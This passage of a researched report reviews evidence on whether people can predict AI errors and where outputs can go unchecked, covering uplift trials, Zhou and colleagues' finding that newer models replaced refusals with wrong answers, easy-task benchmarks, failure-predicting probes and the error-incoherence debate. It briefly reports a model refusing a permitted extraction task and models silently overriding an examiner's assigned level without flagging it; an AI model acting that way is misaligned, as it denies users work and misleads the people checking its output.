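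The researchers nonetheless think the developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that the experiment underestimates the effect. More developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

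Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited. For all these reasons, METR (2026) treats the figures as only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

The missing tasks also make it harder to test the developers' judgement. They held back tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, so the experiment leaves out either some of the largest gains or some of the largest misjudgements, depending on whether they were right.

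METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants cannot choose what to submit. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more, but nobody worked without AI, so the pilot cannot show whether people now judge their overall gain correctly.

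In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data, and speeding up a task adds little value if nobody needed it done.

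Some of these estimates are probably too high. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected or overcorrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, or their work may have suited AI less well. That trial, run by METR, was the only study METR knew of that had collected both self-reports and experimental measurements of the same quantity from the same people. Developers may be right by now that AI makes them faster, but their estimates of how much faster are still largely untested.

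A worker's estimate of how much AI helps can also leave out extra work for colleagues, which the worker may not notice. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity but also lengthened code reviews and increased the share of changes that needed revision.

### Radiologists, entrepreneurs and lawyers

There is evidence from medicine of people making too little use of AI. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's prediction as a number, such as the probability that a patient had pneumonia, and recorded how the radiologists' own estimates changed. The radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction but did not benefit from it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper about how AI recommendations change beliefs, summarizes the researchers' explanation that radiologists gave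 the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own.

Overlap matters because two opinions based on the same evidence provide less information than two independent ones. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a certain shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the probability from 10% to 50%. If the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, the probability should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will multiply the odds by nine again and arrive at 90%.

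Radiologists who give the AI too little weight are underestimating its ability. Ignoring the overlap between its evidence and their own is a mistake in combining the two answers, because it counts the shared evidence twice. Advising radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the underweighting but make the double counting worse.

People may also ignore good advice because a task seems unsuited to a machine. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes overestimating an AI's capability from underestimating it. For underestimation, it cites experiments from 2019, including two field studies with more than 56,000 participants. Consumers gave less weight to an algorithm's advice on tasks that seemed subjective, even though algorithms often did better than people at those tasks. The participants were not professionals, but professionals might make the same mistake with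 work like the brainstorming in the BCG experiment.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare their results with experiments in other occupations. Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya AI-generated business advice and found no overall effect. Stronger entrepreneurs benefited, but weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed the advice. Choi and Schwarcz (2024) found the opposite pattern in law school exams, where AI greatly helped the weakest students and the strongest did worse with it.

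Better law students, like better entrepreneurs, should be able to tell good advice from bad, but this did not protect them, so that ability alone may not explain the Kenyan result. The difference may lie in the work. A chatbot's exam answer may be better than a weak student's and worse than a strong student's, while business advice is useful only if it suits the particular business. These comparisons measure performance, not beliefs, so they cannot show whether the people who did worse expected too much of the AI or failed to recognize a bad answer.

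### Whether training or experience helped

Practice with Cursor did not clearly help the developers in METR's 2025 trial. The slowdown was similar when the researchers excluded each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and it did not clearly change over the first 50 hours of use. Two developers had more than 50 hours of experience, and with both included, the speed-up was roughly zero. The researchers initially knew of only one, who was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to suggest that the skill takes longer to acquire. The other later told them of a mistake in reporting earlier experience, which was more than 100 hours. Two people are too few to show whether long experience helps.

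Using AI does not necessarily correct people's estimates of how much time it saves, and can make them less accurate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants doing simple tasks used AI more often than people had predicted and gained no efficiency from it. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Those who had used it became less accurate about how much time it saves, and afterwards they chose to use it more. The tasks were not professional ones, and AI may save time on longer work.

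Knowledge of the subject seems more useful for some parts of a job than for others. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI on tasks outside their expertise. They brainstormed as well as the experts, but those whose skills were furthest from the subject did 13% worse at carrying out the work. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that AI helped low-ability participants most, but that among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability more accurately benefited more. Someone who overrates their own judgement is likely to override the AI when they should accept its answer.

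Players of the Marvin game could learn when to trust the AI because they won or lost money after each choice. Professionals rarely get such clear feedback. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, and a consultant who recommends the wrong brand may not find out for years. An employer could fill in some of this by timing similar tasks with and without AI, but METR's second experiment suggests that many workers would now object to doing half of their tasks without it.

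## Whether there is a region of tasks where a system can be trusted unchecked

A supervisor who cannot foresee individual errors could still leave some outputs unchecked if there were a safe operating region, meaning a group of tasks on which wrong answers were very rare or very easy to notice. In such a region, the system may make no errors, decline the tasks it cannot do, or make only errors that any user will recognise. In the last case, the outputs need no separate review. For example, someone who asks for the word hidden in a jumble of letters can see at once whether the answer uses the same letters.

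The tolerance for such a region applies to the errors that users miss. If a share e of the outputs in some group are wrong, and users catch a share s of those, then the share that are wrong and slip through is

e × (1 − s)

If 5% of a system's outputs on a group of tasks are wrong and users catch 90% of the errors, 0.5% of the outputs contain undetected errors. The group is a safe region if that figure is within the tolerance and the supervisor can tell which tasks belong to the group.

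### Operating conditions and the validity envelope

Developers of self-driving vehicles already define such a region by specifying the roads, speeds and weather in which a vehicle may drive itself, called its operational design domain. In other conditions the vehicle should hand over to a driver, stop, or not set off. The developer has to have tested the vehicle in the specified conditions, and a person or sensor has to notice when they no longer hold, but nobody has to foresee individual crashes.

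The validity envelope in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* extends the idea to any AI system. Let D be the cases that come up, each consisting of a task i, a system s and a user u. The envelope is the largest part of D, written here as D*, that satisfies two conditions:

V̄(p̂, D*) ≥ ω and E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ] ≤ σ

V̄ is the average validity that the predictor p̂ forecasts for the cases in D*, and ω is the lowest acceptable value. The second expression is the average penalty for inaccurate forecasts in those cases, and σ is the highest acceptable penalty. Together, the two conditions require the system to be good enough in these cases and the forecasts of its validity to be accurate.

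Suppose the clerk with the invoices wants at least 99% of entries to be right and an average penalty of at most 0.01. The 880 typed invoices meet both conditions for the system with clustered errors. No group the clerk can pick out meets them for the system with scattered errors, because the best forecast for every invoice is a 90% chance of being right. If the clerk accepts 90% right and an average penalty of 0.09, all 1,000 invoices qualify for the system with scattered errors.

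Because both conditions concern averages, the envelope can include a few cases that the system handles very badly. The clerk could add ten handwritten invoices to the 880 typed ones and still meet the 99% requirement, although the system would get about eight of those ten wrong. A careful supervisor would therefore want both conditions to hold for each recognisable kind of case as well as overall.

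The formula covers all three kinds of safe region, depending on what counts as a valid outcome, which can include a refusal or a wrong answer that the user catches. It is harder to find a feature that marks the region's boundary. Passengers can see fog, but requests to a chatbot have no obvious equivalent. The natural candidate is how hard a task is for people, which would mean trusting the system with easy tasks and checking its work on hard ones.

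### Thirty-two models on easy and hard tasks

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in September 2024, tested this idea on ten models from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BLOOM family, built by the open scientific collaboration BigScience. The models date from 2020 to 2023, range from the smallest version of GPT-3 to GPT-4, and are now of historical interest. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Developers had "shaped up" the others by training them to follow instructions or give answers that people prefer, and in some cases by adding moderation filters.

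The researchers used five sets of questions:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | More carrying |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | More letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | A less well-known starting city |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | About 1,540 | People's own judgements of difficulty |
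| Transforms | Rework given information, such as the times in an agenda | 730 | Longer texts and more changes |

Zhou and colleagues ran a first human study to put all the tasks on one scale of difficulty, because the number of carries in an addition can't be compared with the number of letters in an anagram. Online participants attempted some of the tasks and judged how hard they were. The researchers used these judgements to score each question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people participants would expect to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea, a town in Spain, scores 93.

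The researchers asked the models each question in 15 natural wordings, which produced about 4.2 million responses. They sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses include refusals, excuses and text that doesn't answer the question.

The models' accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, with a high correlation nearly everywhere. But even easy questions weren't a safe region, because the models failed on some of the easiest ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

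Difficulty can correlate strongly with accuracy even when a model has no safe region. If a model answers 90% of the easiest questions correctly, 80% of the next easiest, and so on, difficulty predicts its accuracy perfectly, but a user who can tolerate at most 5% errors cannot leave any group of questions unchecked. A model that answers everything correctly up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it does have a safe region, and the measure of difficulty concordance that Zhou and colleagues use is highest for models like this. The shaped-up models scored lower on this measure than the raw ones, although they answered more questions correctly.

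The researchers also looked for a safe region that appeared only with certain wordings. A model might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =". Shaped-up models were generally less sensitive to such changes, but some changes still affected them at every level of difficulty. Certain wordings led to fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it worked on a hard problem could get worse results on easy ones.

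### Refusals that became wrong answers

A model that cannot answer a question is still safe to use if it declines. From the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, a shaped-up version from 2022, avoidant answers became much rarer and wrong answers replaced them. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

A new model can give both more correct answers and more wrong answers than its predecessor if it avoids fewer questions. Suppose one model answers 40% of questions correctly, avoids 40% and gets 20% wrong, while its successor answers 60% correctly, avoids 5% and gets 35% wrong. The first model gives a wrong answer to a third of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and its successor does so for seven eighths. Zhou and colleagues call this share ultracrepidarianism, after an old word for giving opinions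 on matters one knows nothing about.

Several LLaMA and BLOOM models have raw and shaped-up versions with the same initial training, so the researchers could separate the effect of shaping from that of size. Among raw models, larger ones gave more wrong answers. The shaped-up versions avoided far fewer questions than the raw ones and gave more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused this by penalizing hedged answers, so the pattern may not hold for models trained differently.

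The drop in avoidance matters less than the figures suggest, because much of the raw models' avoidance was irrelevant text rather than caution. Shaped-up models more often explained that they didn't know, which is an improvement, though an inconsistent one. Still, irrelevant text does users little harm because nobody mistakes it for an answer, whereas a wrong city name looks like a correct answer. Avoidance also hardly increased with difficulty. If the models had reliably declined the hardest questions, those questions would have formed a safe region of their own.

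### Wrong answers that people accepted

In a second human study, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake was rare enough for a safe region only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams.

The GPT models made many mistakes on easy anagrams, but this region was still safe because people could easily check the answers. The models' accuracy alone would not have shown that. On harder questions in the other benchmarks, participants often accepted wrong answers even though they could tell the questions were difficult. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight of these systems is a hazard, especially where the truth is critical.

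That conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. The researchers acknowledge that most participants were not experts, and a geographer would presumably catch more of the wrong cities. The researchers also did not know how often people use each wording in practice, and they left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning, as leading models now do. A model that passes its sums to a calculator should not fail at 3913 plus 92. Even the easiest questions were not always trivial for people. If participants expect 35% of people to get a five-digit sum wrong, a model could be far from perfect and still do better than the person checking it.

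### Easy questions for the newest models

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, tests whether current models still fail at easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts.

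The top five models were nearly perfect on single tries but averaged 85.8% by this rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families. Other strong models fell further, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which passed 73.7% of the families.

Astra's errors must be concentrated in a minority of the families. If it had the same independent 2.2% chance of error on every attempt, it would answer all 16 correctly in about 70% of families (0.978^16), but it did so in 92.4%. There may therefore be large groups of easy questions on which it almost never fails. To benefit from this, a user would need to recognise the error-prone families without running each question many times.

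Whether a prompt includes a picture partly predicts whether a model will get it wrong. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%. Since 316 of the 544 prompts include a picture, these figures imply that the models erred at least about twice as often on prompts with pictures as on those without. More reasoning time also helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. A supervisor could reasonably check every answer that depends on a picture, but the text-only questions were not free of errors, since more than a quarter of the errors had nothing to do with perception.

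None of these percentages estimates how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues started from failures shared on social media and wrote new seed prompts of the same kinds. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to have "shock value", meaning it would look absurd in such a capable model. The exam therefore excludes easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time, and most of the easy questions people ask may be of that sort.

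Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability, a distinction familiar in software engineering. Tests that resemble the intended use may find fewer new faults but give better evidence of how the system will perform in that use. Humanity's First Exam is good at discovering faults. It shows that the best models sometimes fail at easy tasks, but not whether they fail often enough to matter.

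Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models therefore did better than the raters on single attempts. If an office already lets people do such tasks without a second check, a model's 2% or 3% error rate is not by itself a reason to require one for the model.

### Whether the failures share a recognisable kind

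If the remaining failures all came from a few kinds of task, a supervisor could check those tasks and leave the rest unchecked. One candidate is questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because it is close, overlooking that the car has to be there. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 500 two-option questions of this sort about everyday situations. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning.

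The failures were more common in some groups of questions than in others. At least one model failed on 59% of questions about tests of how something works, such as taking a tractor to a mechanic who wants to watch its drive belt, and on 12% of questions about attached labels. But failures occurred in nine of the ten types of constraint that Hu and colleagues distinguished, and in every topic group with at least 12 questions. The researchers do not claim that any group is inherently harder, because the groups differ in size and were not designed for comparison.

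The breakdown also mostly describes one model. At least one of the four models failed on 211 questions, and DeepSeek alone failed on 182 of them. Gemini made only 18 mistakes, so its users can learn little from the breakdown about where it goes wrong.

In each of these questions, an obvious cue points to one answer but a stated condition requires the other. The pattern is real, but a user can seldom apply it in advance, because answering such a question mostly consists of noticing that the condition decides the answer. For example, someone who had already realised that the car must be at the car wash would not need to ask.

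The same researchers also tested models on 2,925 questions that asked which of two similar scientists fitted a description. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous, although one might expect most errors there. Testing a model on the separate facts would not have identified a safe region either. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used little reasoning, it got 23.9% of the questions wrong, and in about 61% of those cases it answered correctly when asked about each scientist separately.

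Changing the task by putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt worked much better. Claude's errors on the 2,925 questions fell from 699 to 5 with little reasoning, and from 182 to 0 with more. Six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level produced no errors. Users can easily see whether a prompt contains the necessary facts, so a rule such as "use it to compare documents that we supply, not to recall facts" is a more promising boundary than how difficult a question looks, though these results cover only one narrow kind of comparison.

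### How much error a region can tolerate

People sensibly rely on maps and accountants that are sometimes wrong, so it is fair to object when someone expects a region of tasks with no errors. The same point weakens the oversight argument that no region is safe because people can't locate the errors, since they need to locate errors only when there are too many to ignore.

The acceptable error rate depends on the stakes and on how many steps build on each other. One wrong entry in a hundred may be acceptable in a list of restaurants but not in a list of drug doses. Rojas points out that a model with a single-try score of 96% to 98% can fail at most long tasks, because small risks accumulate. If an agent has an independent 3% chance of error at each step, it is more likely than not to have made a mistake by the 23rd step.

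Setting a tolerance for a general assistant is difficult because nobody knows in advance what people will ask it or what they will do with the answers. Zhao therefore argues that reliability claims should specify the users and the conditions of use. Reliability also depends on the system's role. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which produced valid plans for 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems, puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. If GPT-4 judges plans instead, what matters is how often it accepts bad ones and how often it rejects good ones, and neither rate can be worked out from its score as a planner.

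A narrow use is easier to test. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment*, had 12 models read a 60-question medical examination and list eight details of each question, such as its type, score and topic. Each model did this three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed on 16% of the everyday questions with tempting answers, got every detail right in all 180 entries. Four other models got at least 93% of entries completely right, and the remaining seven got less than 70% right.

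The kinds of failure matter more here than the averages. Gemini 3.5 Flash was perfect in the one run it completed and refused the task in the other two. A refusal is a nuisance, but it cannot put wrong details into a file. A more dangerous error occurred on one question, where four models replaced the cognitive level the examiner had assigned with one of their own, without flagging the change. Across all completed runs, the models always got a question's type and score right, but they correctly identified which piece of knowledge it tested only 88% of the time. A medical school might leave the type and score unchecked and have a teacher review the rest.

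Three runs on one examination are too few to settle this, since showing that an error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs with no errors among them. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the model and to similar examinations. Somebody still has to notice when the work changes, for instance when a department starts sending scanned pages instead of typed files, because the model may fill in a neat table for the scanned pages too, with no sign that anything has changed.

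## Whether scale and reasoning training make errors harder to foresee

A supervisor who has found a safe region for one model must test again when the developer replaces it, and each replacement may make that testing easier or harder. Developers improve models partly by increasing scale, meaning the size of a model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. They also use reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through long intermediate steps before it answers.

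Scale and reasoning training could affect errors in three ways that people often confuse. Errors may become rarer, the remaining errors may depend less on how hard a task is for people, and they may vary more from one run to the next. Suppose a new version of the invoice system makes 20 errors in 1,000 entries where the old one made 100. If the old errors were all on handwritten invoices and the new ones can occur on any invoice, errors have become both rarer and harder to foresee. Running the system twice would help to find them only if they change from run to run.

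### Whether errors become rarer

Errors on a fixed set of tasks become rarer with more reasoning effort and in newer models. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. Its accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 86.6% on low to 92.0% on high. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy on tests of web research and customer service also rose steadily across 15 models released over 24 months.

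Some people argue, correctly up to a point, that the problem of unpredictable failure will solve itself, because a model that is always right is perfectly predictable. Someone who knows only a model's error rate incurs an average Brier penalty of 0.09 when 10% of outputs are wrong and 0.0099 when 1% are. Under the definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the model with fewer errors is therefore more predictable, even if nobody can tell which of its outputs are wrong.

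This is reassuring for a user deciding whether to trust the next answer, but it doesn't help a supervisor who has to find the wrong ones. If errors fall at random, a clerk reads an average of 10 entries to find one error at the higher rate and 100 at the lower rate. Rabanser and colleagues also reply that the argument holds only near perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to last because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Users also give better models longer and harder work, so the error rate in practice may fall by less than test scores suggest.

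Scale and reasoning training make errors rarer on the same tasks, which improves safety wherever an occasional error is tolerable.

### Whether the remaining errors follow human difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how difficult the same problems were for humans and for a model. They used about 4,000 questions from the AMC, a set of mathematics competitions for school students, each with a difficulty score based on how students had done. They had GPT-OSS-20B attempt each question five times at each reasoning setting.

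The researchers used probes to study which questions were difficult for the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate predictor trained on these activations. The researchers recorded the activations after the model had read a question but before it wrote anything, and fitted a weighted sum of them to the model's success rate. If such a probe predicts well on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the model will succeed, even if the model couldn't express it in words.

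Probes predicted difficulty for humans from the model's activations almost equally well at every effort setting, with a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, with the correlation falling from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The correlation between the difficulty they predicted for the model and difficulty for humans also fell over the same range, from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

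That last result is the most direct evidence that reasoning makes a model's errors follow human difficulty less closely, but it compares human difficulty with the probe's predictions, not with the model's actual failures. Some of the drop in correlation may come from the probe, which became less accurate as reasoning increased, since noisier predictions correlate less with anything. Still, at every setting the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so difficulty for the model is not the same as difficulty for humans.

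The researchers also tried to predict whether the most common of the model's five answers would be correct on the other three problem sets: MATH, GSM8K (school word problems) and the 2025 AIME (a harder competition). They compared the weighted sum, called a linear probe, with a small neural network, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

| Reasoning effort | Correct answers | Linear probe (AUROC) | Neural network probe (AUROC) |
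|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

As the model became more accurate, the linear probe became worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. The neural network recovered most of the loss at high effort, which suggests that the information was still in the activations but could not be extracted with a weighted sum. This recovery did not extend to predicting success rates on the AMC questions, where the correlation for the same kind of network fell from 0.44 at low effort to 0.11 at high effort.

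The decline may be partly due to how few failures were left to predict. At high effort, the model solved 28 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, so the AUROC for that set depends on how the probe ranked two failures, yet it is one of three figures in the average. On programming problems, accuracy barely changed with effort (77%, 77% and 79%), and neither did the linear probe's AUROC (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69). The experiment also covered only one fairly small model, and it varied how much the model reasoned, not its training.

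Lugoloobi and colleagues also noticed that the model wrote more on problems that people find hard, including many it could solve. They interpret the length of its reasoning more as a sign that people would find the problem hard than as a sign that the model will fail. But longer answers were also less often correct, and this pattern was stronger at higher settings, so a supervisor could still reasonably treat unusually long reasoning as a warning.

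### How well human working time predicts failure

The best evidence that failures still follow human difficulty comes from long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR collected 170 tasks, recorded how long they took people who completed them, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a curve for each agent. In the notation of Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the curve is

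S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, an agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If β were 0, its chance of success would be 50% at every length and human time would be useless for predicting failure.

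*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time humans need for METR's software tasks strongly predicts how difficult the tasks are for AI, as estimated from the results of every system that attempted them. A supervisor of coding agents therefore has good reason to expect more failures on tasks that take a human a day than on tasks that take ten minutes. The paper does recommend interpreting jumps in the time horizon differently when they occur between 2 and 30 minutes.

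The evidence is thinner for the newest models because they succeed on most of METR's tasks. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, the tasks used for the original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Human difficulty is also a weaker guide to agent difficulty in other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. Agents had difficulty with 76.3% of the tasks rated hard for people, 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Tasks that were harder for people were more often hard for agents, but someone who checked only the hard tasks would have skipped many that agents struggled with. Many of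 the mismatches involved seeing and timing, such as closing a pop-up window that moves. People do this easily, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do it reliably.

A horizon measured on one kind of task may therefore not apply to another. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats horizons as useful summaries of a particular test, not as measurements of how models work. It compares METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take, and finds that both rank the models very similarly.

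Even among METR's tasks, two of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Zhao describes an analysis by Moss (2026) that accounts for these differences. In that analysis, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it is calculated for a typical task or for the average over all tasks of that length. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave tasks below a certain length unchecked.

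When tasks take people anywhere from minutes to hours, the remaining errors of capable models still follow human difficulty closely enough to help predict them. Reasoning probably weakens this link on competition mathematics, though the evidence comes from one model and its probes. Zhou and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions lowered difficulty concordance, but the models they studied are now old. Human difficulty helps least when all the tasks are easy for people, as are those that models fail in Humanity's First Exam.

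### Whether errors vary more from run to run

Hägele and colleagues asked whether more capable models make consistent or scattered errors. They ran models at least 30 times per question and calculated error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance rather than bias. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models.

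Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every setting. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question to control for difficulty. Runs longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, but about the same accuracy.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the link between long reasoning and scattered errors could still come from the questions. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify several, whatever model produces it. That would weaken the result as a claim about how models work. Under either explanation, a supervisor could still treat long runs as a warning of scattered errors.

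*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may make errors because it loses track of instructions it read thousands of words earlier. It proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent acts and seeing whether the error disappears. The idea is plausible, but the post reports no such experiment.

The effect of scale depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. As these models got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it consistently,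 so variance made up a growing share of their error.

### What a rising share of variance means

A model's error-incoherence can rise while its answers become more consistent. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04:

small model: 0.10 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.33

larger model: 0.04 / (0.02 + 0.04) = 0.67

The larger model's error-incoherence is twice as high because its bias fell proportionally more than its variance. Its variance is still less than half as large, and its total error is four fifths lower.

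The dispute that followed centred on this distinction. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argued that readers would take "incoherence" to mean general confusion, when the paper measured only the make-up of the errors. By that measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the results for scale were, on balance, evidence against the paper's headline claim, because larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions and only slightly more incoherent on the hardest group.

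In a reply made on their behalf, the researchers conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract that Hägele and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference uses "incoherence", while a revised version uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He described incoherence's relationship with scale as complex and its relationship with task length as "extremely robust".

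In a later criticism of the calculation, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran the published code on invented answers to a three-option question. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000 for incoherence, the maximum. One that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125, and one that spread its answers evenly over the three options scored 0.940. This is because bias measures how far a model's usual answer is from the right one. When the usual answer is right, bias is almost zero, so the formula counts every lapse as variance, however rare. A model whose usual answer is right on more questions will therefore tend to score as more incoherent.

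Graham and colleagues then measured variation directly in three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3). They calculated how spread out the answers were, how often two runs disagreed, how often a run departed from the model's most common answer, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. The result was the same on the science questions.

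These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Larger models contradict themselves less, and a larger share of their remaining errors are on questions they usually answer correctly. Such errors are hard to foresee, because the model can fail at a task it has handled before. They are also the easiest to remove by repeating the question and taking the most common answer.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the example above, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.06 to 0.03. Repetition is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

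Giving models a larger reasoning budget, which lets them think for longer, also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This can be consistent with the finding about long runs, because a budget applies to all of a model's runs, while an unusually long run on one question may be a sign that the model is struggling. The difference between long and short runs was much larger than the effect of the budget.

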